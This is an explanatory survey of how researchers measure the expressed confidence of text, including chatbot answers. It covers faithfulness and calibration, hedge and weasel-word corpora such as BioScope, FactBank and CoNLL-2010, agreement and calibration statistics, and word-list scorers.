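# Automatically measuring how confident a piece of generated text sounds

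## What does it mean for a text to sound confident?

Expressed confidence is how sure a text sounds to a reader, judged from its wording alone. "The capital is definitely Lima" expresses more confidence than "The capital is probably Lima". Researchers have built programs, called scorers here, that try to make this judgement automatically. A scorer takes free text that contains no percentage and returns a label or a number. Its builders check it against reference ratings, which are human readers' judgements of the same text. Researchers have not settled on a name for expressed confidence. They also call it "linguistic confidence", "decisiveness" or "assertiveness", and "verbal uncertainty" refers to the same scale in reverse.

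Much of the current interest comes from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They answer in fluent prose, and users usually have only that prose to go by. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Columbia Journalism Review ran in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. The 7.5% figure depends on which phrases someone decided to count. Judging whether more of the answers should have included such a phrase also requires a measure of how sure the model was, separate from how sure it sounded and whether it was right.

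### Four quantities in one reply

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use the example of a reply to the request "Tell me about Barack Obama". The reply begins "Barack Obama is an American politician." and continues "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." It makes two assertions, or claims that can be considered separately, one about his being an American politician and one about his birth year.

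Its expressed confidence is fairly low, because of "I think" and "I'm not sure". Its internal confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is. Yona and colleagues calculate it by asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of new answers that do not contradict the original one. If 18 of the 20 are compatible with 1961, internal confidence is 0.9. Numerical confidence is the percentage that the model states when asked for one. Correctness is whether the answer matches the facts, and Obama was born in 1961.

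Any of these can move while the others stay put. The numbers below are invented, and each row after the first changes one column.

| Case | Expressed | Internal | Numerical | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply as it stands | 0.4 | 0.9 | 90% | yes |
| The wording becomes "He was born in 1961." | 0.95 | 0.9 | 90% | yes |
| Half of the repeated answers give another year | 0.4 | 0.5 | 90% | yes |
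| The model states 60% when asked | 0.4 | 0.9 | 60% | yes |
| The reply has 1962, which the model has learned by mistake | 0.4 | 0.9 | 90% | no |

Yona and colleagues tested five models with an ordinary prompt, and none of them hedged at all, although their repeated answers to the same question often disagreed. The answers therefore all expressed the highest confidence, while the models' internal confidence varied. When the prompt included examples of hedging, the reply "The producer of 'No Clue' was Carl Bessai" changed to one that named the same man after "I'm not certain, but I believe".

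*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls confident errors like those in the last row "honest mistakes", because firm wording would accurately report the model's internal confidence but still mislead the reader about the world. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, the match between expressed and internal confidence, from calibration, the match between either kind of confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

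Internal confidence is the least well established of the four because nobody observes it directly. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared several signals across 23 open models and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, the wording, and the stated percentage. In a smaller check with freely written answers, token probability (the probability of each successive piece of text) did worse than the wording. They explain that in free text it measures fluency more than belief.

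Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, use a different measure. They take the model's own stated uncertainty score, rescale it against known answers, and so use numerical confidence as a proxy for internal confidence. Two papers that report a gap between a model's internal confidence and how confident it sounds may therefore be comparing different things.

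### Hedges, boosters and their other uses

Linguists use the term epistemic modality for the ways a language marks how a claim relates to what the speaker knows or believes. English uses modal verbs (may, might, must), adverbs ("perhaps", "probably", "certainly") and phrases such as "I think". Other languages also use verb endings or particles. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. Both are called epistemic markers. Ulmer and colleagues give the example "You misunderstood this paragraph", which a speaker can boost with "I am sure that" or hedge as "You might have misunderstood this paragraph".

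A colleague who has no doubt about the misunderstanding may well choose that hedged version out of politeness. People hedge more when they address a manager, a teacher or a parent, and they boost to persuade, so the markers partly reflect the relationship between the speakers. Hedges can also make a description less precise without making the speaker less certain. Someone who calls a man "sort of tall" has seen him clearly but is using "tall" loosely. In other cases, the marker describes someone else's view. In "Critics think the bridge is unsafe", "think" applies to the critics, and the writer may or may not agree with them. German can mark a reported view with the modal verb *sollen*, as in *Sie soll krank sein* ("She is said to be ill").

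Text can also convey doubt without any marker. Yona and colleagues give an example in their instructions to an LLM judge (a language model prompted to act as a scorer). The example answer places a television plot point "in either the first or second episode" of a season, with no wording that a list of hedges would catch. They give the claim that it was the first episode an example score of 0.5.

### Two definitions of the target

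If marker words are neither necessary nor sufficient, a scorer needs some other account of what it is supposed to recover. Yona and colleagues define *perceived decisiveness* as the probability that a reader would give to an assertion A being true, going only by the reply R and the question Q:

dec(A; R, Q) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to an answer after hearing it. In the paper's example, the question is which city is England's 29th largest, and a listener would assign Bournemouth a lower probability after hearing "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" than after hearing just "Bournemouth".

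"Going only by the reply" requires readers to set aside what they already know. Otherwise, a reader who knows Obama's birthday will give 1961 a score close to 1 however much the reply hedges. The definition also doesn't specify how much the reader trusts the speaker, so someone who distrusts chatbots might give 0.6 to even the firmest wording. Terranova and colleagues instead asked their raters how likely the AI seems to consider its own answer correct, which in principle keeps the raters' distrust out of the number.

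The rival definition is based on the manner of the language rather than on probability. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 14 coders to rate assertiveness from 0 to 10, where 0 means hesitant or non-committal language and 10 means decisive language that leaves no room for doubt. The coders rated the text as a whole rather than individual claims.

On most sentences the two will rise and fall together. They come apart on this one:

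"There is definitely no way to tell whether Obama was born in 1961."

The language belongs near the top of the assertiveness scale. Yet a reader who has only this sentence has no reason to believe that Obama was born in 1961, so the perceived decisiveness of that claim is middling at best. Ghafouri and colleagues encountered this problem in practice with explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its fact-checking verdicts, some of which stated firmly that the evidence was insufficient. One explanation, about what insured Floridians pay for the uninsured, gave four reasons why the dollar figure was hard to assess and scored 0.68 out of 1 for assertiveness. To handle such texts, they added a separate step that classified each explanation as asserting that the statement was true, asserting that it was false, or doing neither.

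The definitions agree on the sentence above if the assertion being judged is "there is no way to tell", because a reader would give that a high probability. Perceived decisiveness therefore depends on first deciding which claim is at issue. Assertiveness ratings skip that decision, which makes them much easier to collect for a long argumentative text with no single checkable claim. But they are not probabilities, and dividing a rating of 7 out of 10 by ten does not turn it into one. Measures of faithfulness subtract internal confidence from expressed confidence, so perceived decisiveness suits them better.

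### What to score, and what to return

A scorer can work on words, sentences, assertions or whole replies. In the Obama reply, a word-level method picks out "think" and "not sure". A sentence-level method finds one plain sentence and one hedged one, which match the reply's two assertions. But a sentence can contain more than one assertion. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed version, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", where a single score for the sentence blends a flat claim with a doubtful one. Scoring by assertion keeps them apart, but only if the scorer correctly identifies the scope of "possibly", the part of the sentence it applies to. A score for the whole reply loses the distinction.

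Measuring confidence from single words has another weakness. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier methods for overlooking how markers occur together and interact with their context. "I think" followed by "but I'm not sure" sounds less confident than "I think" alone, but a lexicon that lists each phrase separately doesn't record this. Yeh, Dong and colleagues score the full statement instead.

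The form of the output varies too. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 scheme with three labels: don't know, uncertain and confident. Labels are easy to apply but coarse. A split into hedged and unhedged, for example, puts "I'm almost sure" in the same class as "I have no idea". A ranking, like the one between the two Bournemouth answers, needs no scale. Tao and colleagues instead use a number, the average of at least three human scores between 0 and 100.

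A single number doesn't show whether readers agreed, so Yeh et al. and Terranova et al. return a distribution over the probabilities that different readers perceive. Both use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β), and the sum α+β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more. For example, Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.05, so readers agree more closely on a phrase described by Beta(60, 40).

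### The statistics

Suppose a reader labels 4 of 10 sentences as hedged, and a word list flags 5, including 3 of the reader's 4. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the reader also labeled as hedged, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the reader's hedged sentences that the list flagged, 3/4 = 0.75. The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. A list that flagged all ten sentences would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.40 and its F-score 0.57.

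Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. The list and the reader agree on 7 of the 10 sentences, 3 that both mark as hedged and 4 that neither does. But if a list flagged half of all sentences at random and a reader marked 40% as hedged, they would still agree on half of the sentences (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. In the three-way sorting by Ghafouri and colleagues, human and GPT-4 labels agreed on 86.7% of texts, a kappa of 0.75.

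For numbers, take four replies and two imaginary scorers.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Pearson | Spearman | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | | |
| Scorer A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| Scorer B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.038 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Both run from −1 to 1. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences. Scorer A has perfect correlations but rates the most hesitant reply 0.3 too high, so a good correlation alone does not justify reading the scores as probabilities.

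Mean squared error does reflect that gap, but it depends on the scale: an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 100 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some papers first standardise both sets of scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The error then equals 2 × (1 − Pearson correlation) and no longer reflects differences in level. The best judge in Liu and colleagues' test on longer texts had a Pearson correlation of 0.680 and an error of 0.635, close to the 0.640 that this formula gives.

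Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with correctness. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose six of ten answers have a confidence of 0.9 and three of those six are right, while the other four have a confidence of 0.3 and one is right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.40 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. In the free-answer check by Terranova and colleagues, the ECE was 0.537 for token probability and 0.490 for the wording, both very poor given that a perfect score is 0.

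A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence is of little use. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Papers on calibration therefore often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always gives 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

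## How have researchers labelled uncertainty in text?

Researchers began marking uncertainty in text long before chatbots existed. Most of them wanted to extract facts automatically, and a program that collects protein interactions from biology papers should not store "might inhibit" as though it meant "inhibits". To build and test such programs they needed corpora, collections of text in which people had marked the uncertain parts by hand. The corpora record quite different things, which is easiest to see by marking up one invented sentence under each set of rules:

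"Although the trial was small, some experts say the drug may prevent strokes."

### A label for the whole sentence

In the simplest schemes, annotators mark only whether a sentence contains any speculation. Light, Qiu and Srinivasan (2004), in *The Language of Bioscience*, had four annotators sort sentences from biomedical abstracts into definite, low speculative and high speculative. A claim was low speculative if the work in the abstract supported it directly but left other explanations open, and high speculative if the authors extrapolated beyond their results. A whole sentence counted as speculative if any part of it was. Annotators had to go by what the author meant, and the guidelines deliberately gave no rule such as "mark every sentence with a form of *suggest*".

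Under these guidelines, the stroke sentence is speculative because it contains "may prevent strokes". The label also covers the size of the trial, which nobody doubts. Reports of other people's speculation count too, so it doesn't matter that the experts are the ones speculating.

Light and colleagues had two annotators label sentences from 63 abstracts on gene regulation as speculative or definite. The annotators' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.68. Another pair reached 0.63 on the closing sentences of 100 abstracts on Crohn's disease. The gene regulation annotators also graded how speculative each speculative sentence was, high or low, but their kappa for the grade was only 0.03. Of the 52 sentences both called speculative, they gave 31 the same grade, when chance alone would have produced about 30. Light and colleagues suggested dropping the distinction between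 high and low.

*Weakly Supervised Learning for Hedge Classification in Scientific Literature* (Medlock and Briscoe, 2007) uses tighter guidelines that focus on borderline cases. They count as hedges statements that something "remains to be elucidated", speculative questions, and hedges reported from earlier work, so the stroke sentence qualifies again. They exclude behavior that occurs only some of the time ("proteins with single BIR domains can also have functions in cell cycle regulation") and confident reports of other people's findings. One of the two authors and an outside genetics expert labeled 1,537 sentences from papers on the fruit fly, 380 of which ended up labeled speculative. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.93, or 0.98 after they corrected hedges that one of them had overlooked. The tighter guidelines probably helped, but they can't be credited with the whole rise from 0.68, because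 the texts and annotators were also different.

Medlock and Briscoe also trained a detector with very little labeled text. They started with 6,423 sentences that contained "suggest" or "likely" and 7,541 from which they had removed the obvious hedges. A simple probabilistic model then repeatedly rated sentences from an unlabeled pool of 300,000 and added those most and least likely to be speculative to the training set. Ganter and Strube (2009), in *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, report that the best version's precision and recall were equal at 0.76. The model's ranking of hedge words began with "suggest", "likely" and "may", but it placed "Taken" above "probably" because biologists often write "Taken together, these results suggest".

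### Hedge words and their scope

The BioScope corpus, which Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, describe, separates the trial's size from the drug's effect by marking each hedge word, or cue, and its scope:

Although the trial was small, some experts say the drug (**may** prevent strokes).

Annotators made the cue, the words that express uncertainty, as short as possible, and its scope, the words the uncertainty applies to, as long as the syntax allowed. A program can then discard everything in the scope and usually treat the rest as fact. Sometimes the shortest possible cue is a phrase. In "Mild bladder wall thickening (**raises the question of** cystitis)", the cue is in bold and the parentheses enclose its scope. The cue is the whole phrase because neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative by itself. The thickening is outside the scope because the radiologist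 saw it.

The scope of a verb or auxiliary usually runs from the cue to the end of the clause. In "It seems that the treatment is successful", for example, the scope starts at "seems". In "The treatment seems to be successful", it starts at the beginning of the sentence instead, because "the treatment" is part of the uncertain claim.

Annotators also had to decide whether a candidate word was a hedge in its context. In a description of fruit-fly larvae that "appear 2 d after their heterozygous siblings", "appear" is literal and not a hedge. The word "or" was speculative in 98.08% of its uses in radiology reports, where it tends to separate two possible diagnoses, but in only 8.85% of its uses in scientific abstracts.

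BioScope has more than 20,000 sentences, from 1,954 radiology reports, 1,273 abstracts and nine full papers. In each part, 13% to 19% of sentences contain a hedge. Two linguists annotated everything separately, and a third resolved their differences. Vincze and colleagues measured agreement as the F-score of one annotator's markings against the other's. For hedge cues, it was 0.84 in the radiology reports, 0.79 in the abstracts and 0.78 in the full papers. For scopes, the words each cue applies to, it was 0.82, 0.77 and 0.63, counting only scopes that matched at both ends. Scopes were harder to determine in longer and more literary sentences.

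### Weasel words in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors call a phrase a weasel if it offers an opinion without saying whose it is, and they can add a tag after it to ask for a rewrite. In the stroke sentence, the clearest example is "some experts". An editor could fix it by naming the experts, but the drug's effect would remain just as uncertain.

Ganter and Strube used the tags that Wikipedia editors put on weasel words as free annotation. They gathered 168,923 sentences from copies of Wikipedia made between 2006 and 2008, using only articles with at least one tag, and found just 437 tags. Editors delete a tag when they repair the sentence. They also miss many weasel words, so an untagged sentence may still contain one. As a check, four annotators labeled the same 50 sentences by hand, with an overall kappa of 0.65 and pairwise kappas between 0.45 and 0.80.

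Their first detector scored each word by how often and how closely it came before a tag. It reached an F-score of 0.70 at recovering the tags on a balanced test set, but only 0.59 against hand-assigned labels. A second version matched patterns such as "some people", "it is believed" and adverbs like "probably". It did about as well on the tags (0.68) and much better on the hand-assigned labels (0.69), apparently because it caught weasel words the editors had missed.

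### The CoNLL-2010 shared task

A 2010 competition at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, combined these two lines of work. In this kind of competition, called a shared task, teams train systems on labeled examples from the organizers and then run them on the same unseen test set. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010), in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, report on the 23 teams that took part. The first task was to sort sentences from biomedical papers and Wikipedia into certain and uncertain. The second was to find each cue and its scope, in the biomedical papers only.

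The biomedical training data was 14,541 sentences from BioScope's abstracts and full papers, and the test set was 5,003 sentences from 15 new articles, with 790 of the sentences uncertain. For Wikipedia, the organizers collected paragraphs that had once carried a weasel tag and had annotators mark the weasel phrases again. This produced 11,111 training sentences and 9,634 test sentences, and 2,234 of the test sentences were uncertain. The table shows the winner in each category. The cue scores cover only the teams that chose to submit cues, and only four did so for Wikipedia.

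| What the system had to find | Precision | Recall | Best F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biomedical | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.864 |
| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | 0.720 | 0.517 | 0.602 |
| Exact cues, biomedical | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Exact cues, Wikipedia | 0.630 | 0.257 | 0.365 |
| Exact cues with exact scopes, biomedical | 0.596 | 0.552 | 0.573 |

The best systems on biomedical sentences used sequence labelling. They classified each word as part of a cue or not, using the words around it, and marked the sentence as uncertain if they found at least one cue. On Wikipedia, the best systems classified the sentence as a whole using a bag of words, which records which words a sentence contains. Farkas and colleagues attribute the difference to biologists hedging in a few regular patterns, which makes a cue's neighbours informative, while weasel words take many forms.

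Recall was the main problem on Wikipedia, where every team's recall was lower than its precision and the winner missed nearly half of the uncertain sentences. Possible weasel words include "probably", "many", "widely", "legendary" and "one of the largest". Most of these are harmless in most sentences, and the organizers deliberately included paragraphs that used them harmlessly. Whether "many critics" counts as a weasel phrase may depend on whether a source follows, or on which claims an encyclopedia should support with a source, and these are separate questions from how sure the writer sounds.

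Finding scopes was harder than finding cues, partly because each system started from the cues it had detected, so a missed cue also meant a missed scope. The scoring was also strict, and a system got no credit for a scope that had the right words but also included a bracketed citation at the end. Scopes can also be nested, as in "may indicate early reactive airways disease", where "may" and "indicate" each have their own scope. But the results also depended on how well a system placed the boundaries. The team with the best cue detection (0.81) scored only 0.33 on scopes, while the team that won on scopes had a lower cue score (0.77).

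The winning score of 0.573 was not far below the 0.63 agreement between BioScope's two annotators when they marked scopes in full papers, the type of text in the test set. But the more experienced annotator's scopes matched the final version at 0.90, so the rules could be learned.

### Degrees of certainty, and whose certainty

FactBank, a corpus of 208 news reports, distinguishes "may prevent" from "will probably prevent", which none of the labels described so far do. It also attaches its labels to events, each represented by a single word such as "prevent", and gives each event a separate label for every source with a view on it. Annotators following *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) first find words such as "say" or "believe" that introduce a source, then identify the sources, and then choose a label for each pair of event and source.

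In *From structure to interpretation*, Saurí and Pustejovsky use labels that combine a degree of certainty (certain, probable or possible) with positive or negative. Another label covers a source who knows the answer but doesn't reveal it ("John knows whether Mary came"), and a final one covers a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit. To choose between neighboring degrees, annotators add a contradicting clause and check whether the sentence still sounds acceptable. "It may not change for a couple of years, but it most probably will" is acceptable English, so "may not" expresses possibility. "I think it's not going to change, but it probably will" sounds wrong, so "I think" expresses probability.

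In the stroke sentence, the experts present "prevent" as possible, while the writer is uncommitted and only reports what they say. Sources can disagree more sharply, as in Saurí and Pustejovsky's example, where the newspaper *Izvestiya* says the G-7 leaders pretended that everything was fine in Russia's economy. The leaders, as the newspaper portrays them, present the economy as certainly fine, *Izvestiya* presents it as certainly not fine, and the writer of the sentence takes no position.

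FactBank has 9,472 events and 13,460 labels, and its annotators agreed on the values with a kappa of 0.81. However, only 5% of the labels are probable or possible values, while about 58% are "certain, positive" and 34% are "uncommitted".

FactBank's annotators had to ignore how trustworthy a source was and anything they knew about the world. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) studied what ordinary readers would conclude without that restriction. They recruited 177 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge 642 events that FactBank had labelled from the author's point of view. Ten people judged each event, choosing from seven of FactBank's values to say whether it had happened or would happen.

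The readers often treated a reported event as a fact. At least six of the ten agreed on 500 of the events, 156 of which FactBank had marked as uncommitted. The readers called 94 of those 156 certain and only 21 uncommitted. When a company said that its chief financial officer had resigned, for example, all ten readers were certain that he had. If a source hedged, readers generally applied the hedge to the event. When some military officials said that the number of Iraqi prisoners "may have climbed above 8,000", seven readers chose possible and three chose probable. The stroke sentence would presumably get a similar split.

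Readers also interpreted the same hedge differently in different sentences. All ten thought that new computers "expected to reach the market early next year" would probably arrive, but when a brewer "is expected" to raise its market share to 42.5%, six thought the increase was only possible. They must have been judging the forecast as well as the wording.

The ten readers' labels in de Marneffe and colleagues' study are a doubtful guide to expressed confidence, but they are good evidence that a single correct label may not exist. Overall kappa was 0.53, rising to 0.66 when the researchers merged the degrees of certainty and kept only positive, negative and unknown. All ten readers agreed on 26% of the events. On another 25%, two different labels got at least three votes each, and many of these splits are hard to blame on careless readers. De Marneffe and colleagues concluded that a corpus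 should keep the whole spread of answers. Newer work on chatbots uses Beta distributions for the same reason.

### Ratings of certainty

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, asked for a rating directly. Annotators read a scientific finding from a news story or an abstract and rated how certain it seemed to them on a six-point scale. In a separate round, they noted which of six aspects the finding mentioned and whether the language about each was certain or uncertain:

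- number ("approximately 250 individuals")
- extent ("mainly composed of agate")
- probability ("could possibly cure cancer")
- condition ("if the medicine can be made shelf-stable")
- framing, meaning how the author presents the finding ("we suspect" against "we conclude")
- suggestion, meaning advice or future action ("patients probably need more medicine")

The stroke sentence expresses uncertainty about probability, and its overall rating would be low. Annotators gave a score of 1.0 to a similar finding from a news story, in which a researcher said jet lag "might be linked" to cancer. Overall ratings were much lower when the doubt was about probability or a suggestion, but only slightly lower when it was about a number or an extent. A count of hedges misses this difference because it treats "approximately" and "possibly" alike.

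Pei and Jurgens used a list of hedge words, but the correlation between the number of hedges in a finding and its certainty rating had a magnitude of only 0.55. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no word from the list and was rated 1.5 for certainty. A recommendation about how to characterize liquid-repellent surfaces contained four listed words, including "should" and "rather", and was rated 4.0.

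Pei and Jurgens's dataset has 1,551 findings with an overall rating and 1,760 with aspect labels, and 1,144 of them have both. Agreement by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for the overall rating and averaged 0.57 for the aspects. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and it can also account for how far apart two ratings are. Pei and Jurgens contrast the 0.67 with a kappa of 0.41 for an earlier five-level scheme for news, but note that the two statistics are only roughly comparable. Unlike people who read a chatbot's answers, their annotators were trained for the task. They had an hour of training, only those who matched a reference set stayed on, and they then went through four rounds of practice and discussion.

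### Applying the labels to chatbot answers

People wrote all the text in these corpora before ChatGPT existed, mostly for publication or medical records. This may matter for a detector, because the words that signal uncertainty can vary with the kind of document. Even within biomedicine, "or" was almost always a hedge in one kind of document and almost never in another.

A system's precision also depends on the share of sentences that are hedged. The winning CoNLL system on biomedical sentences found 87.7% of the uncertain ones and wrongly flagged about 2.9% of the certain ones. Because 16% of the sentences were uncertain, its precision was 0.85. If both rates stayed the same on chatbot answers, precision would fall to 0.71 if 7.5% of the sentences contained a hedge, and to 0.38 if 2% did. At 2%, most of the reported hedges would be false alarms. Such low shares are realistic, since Yona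 and colleagues found no hedging in models' answers to an ordinary prompt.

Scope rules also fit conversation badly. In "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", BioScope's annotators could mark "think" and include the birth year in its scope. The second hedge leaves out what the speaker is unsure about, and in such elliptical clauses BioScope limits the scope to the cue itself. A program that followed this rule would find "not sure" but wouldn't connect it to 1961, although any reader would.

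Several schemes label text as uncertain for reasons that have little to do with how sure the speaker sounds. The Wikipedia guidelines list "clearly" and "obviously" as possible weasel words, so a detector trained on text labelled this way could take a chatbot's expressions of certainty as signs of uncertainty. Medlock and Briscoe's rule about missing knowledge puts a flat "Nobody knows what causes this" in the same class as "This may cause it". Pei and Jurgens label a statement that a vaccine is "effective for 76% of chances" as uncertain about probability, though the author may be sure of the 76%.

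Attributed claims can get different labels under different schemes. A chatbot that has searched the web might write "According to the manufacturer, the battery lasts ten hours." Under FactBank's scheme, the writer is uncommitted about the battery life, but most of the readers in the study by de Marneffe and colleagues would probably call the claim certain. A scorer of expressed confidence should return something closer to the readers' label, as long as they are responding to the wording and not to the manufacturer's reputation. The study's instructions didn't separate the two.

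A detector can also do well on these corpora without learning to interpret text as a reader does. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, tested BERT, a language model widely used for such tasks at the time, on several English factuality datasets. It scored well on most of them by using surface patterns that correlated with certain labels, but it failed where a reader has to infer what the speaker means. Tao and colleagues and Terranova and colleagues have since collected human ratings for chatbot answers, the kind of text a scorer will be used on, and these ratings record how strong the expressed confidence is.

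## How much can a word list detect?

The simplest scorer looks up the words of a text in a lexicon, a list of hedges and boosters, and turns the matches into a number. It needs no training on labelled sentences. Social scientists have measured certainty this way for decades, and researchers later used the same method to measure how often chatbots hedge.

### The steps

A typical program works like this:

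1. Split the text into words (tokenise it) and put them in lower case.
2. Search for the entries on the list, longest first, so that "not sure" matches before "sure".
3. Reverse a match if "not", "no", "cannot" or a similar word is one of the two words before it.
4. Give each match its weight.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the length of the text, or average the weights of the matches.

This example uses a list of four entries with invented weights from 0 (very uncertain) to 9 (very certain): "not sure" 1, "I think" 4, "definitely" 8.5 and "absolute certainty" 9. The table shows the average weight and a cruder score, the number of boosters minus the number of hedges per 100 words.

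| Answer | Matches | Count per 100 words | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is definitely Lima. | definitely | +25 | 8.5 |
| I think it is Lima, but I'm not sure. | I think; not sure | −22 | 2.5 |
| I cannot say with absolute certainty that it is Lima. | absolute certainty | +10 | 9.0 |

The third answer wrongly gets the highest average confidence score of the three because "cannot" is three words before the matched word, and the negation rule doesn't reach that far. Extending the rule to three words would fix this, but it would also wrongly reverse the score for "definitely" in "No, it is definitely Lima".

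Another solution is to list negated phrases as separate entries. Conversational Featurizer's documentation, *Certainty*, describes a text analysis program that does this with weights from the Certainty Lexicon, a list published in 2023. "I'm not too sure" scores 0.7 out of 9, and "I'm confident that she is on her way" scores 8.4. "My name is Emily" matches no entries, so it gets the midpoint, 4.5.

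The last step has problems too. "It is definitely Lima, a city on the Pacific coast" sounds as sure as the first answer, but its count drops from 25 to 10 because the sentence is longer. Averaging the weights avoids this, but then a second hedge can raise the score. If "maybe" has a weight of 2, adding it to "I'm not sure" raises the average from 1 to 1.5. Long texts also need a rule for combining sentence scores. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, found that averaging flattened the differences between papers, because most papers had only a few uncertain sentences among many neutral ones. They instead used the score of each paper's least certain sentence.

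### Where the lists come from

The linguist Ken Hyland compiled lists of hedges and boosters from grammars, dictionaries and earlier studies for his research on academic writing. He read each match in context before counting it, a check that automatic counts skip. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people used Hyland's hedges roughly 40% more often than language models did when giving advice. Its list of boosters came from a separate study of American English and gave a less consistent result. That list includes "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well", and the researchers suspected it was unreliable because these words have many other uses.

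Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program from psychology, reports the percentage of a text's words in each of its categories. Its tentative category contains words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and its certitude category contains words that express certainty. Human judges decided which words belonged in each category, and the developers checked whether words in the same category tended to occur in the same texts. This check shows that a category is coherent, but the category's percentage may still not match how sure the writer sounds to a reader.

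Loughran and McDonald (2016) surveyed the use of text analysis in finance, where their own word lists are standard. They published the lists in 2011, after studying the annual reports of American companies. Their strong modal words include "must" and "will", and their weak ones include "might" and "possibly". They tested the lists against outcomes such as trading volume and share price volatility. A list can predict these without matching a reader's impression of confidence, because a company that often writes "might" may be in a risky business.

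Rocklage, He and colleagues (2023) created the Certainty Lexicon in *Beyond Sentiment* to measure how sure consumers are of their opinions. Each entry has its own weight, so the lexicon can distinguish degrees of certainty that a plain word count would treat as equal. They tested it on social media posts and online reviews and in laboratory experiments, and found it more accurate than earlier tools. Of the validations for the four lists, this one comes closest to testing expressed confidence. But being sure you liked a restaurant is different from being sure of a fact, and none of the lists was designed for chatbot answers.

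### Counting markers in chatbot answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a word list from language models' own replies. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude-2 and versions of LLaMA-2, 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, a total of 125,244 queries. They read replies, noted the markers of confidence or doubt, and wrote search patterns to find them. Then they checked a random sample of 100 markers by hand, and repeated the process six times until accuracy was above 90%. The final list had 76 boosters and 105 hedges.

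With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any marker. Across the other prompts, most of which asked the models to express their certainty, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Answers with a booster were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge.

The hand check supports these counts mainly by showing that the detected markers were real. It sampled only detected markers, so it can't show how many the patterns missed. Zhou and colleagues also warn that other researchers may need to adapt the scheme to different kinds of text. They applied it to answers that people had compared in pairs, and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. A 10% error in a rate of 5% would be about as large as this gap of half a percentage point. The conclusion that people disfavour hedged answers therefore depends on the patterns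 working about equally well on both groups.

They also tested how readers respond to the markers in a trivia game about capital cities. Twenty-five people in the United States saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on 89% of boosted openings, 86% of plain ones and 10% of hedged ones. Conversational Featurizer gives a plain statement the midpoint score, which is therefore probably much too low for a chatbot's answer.

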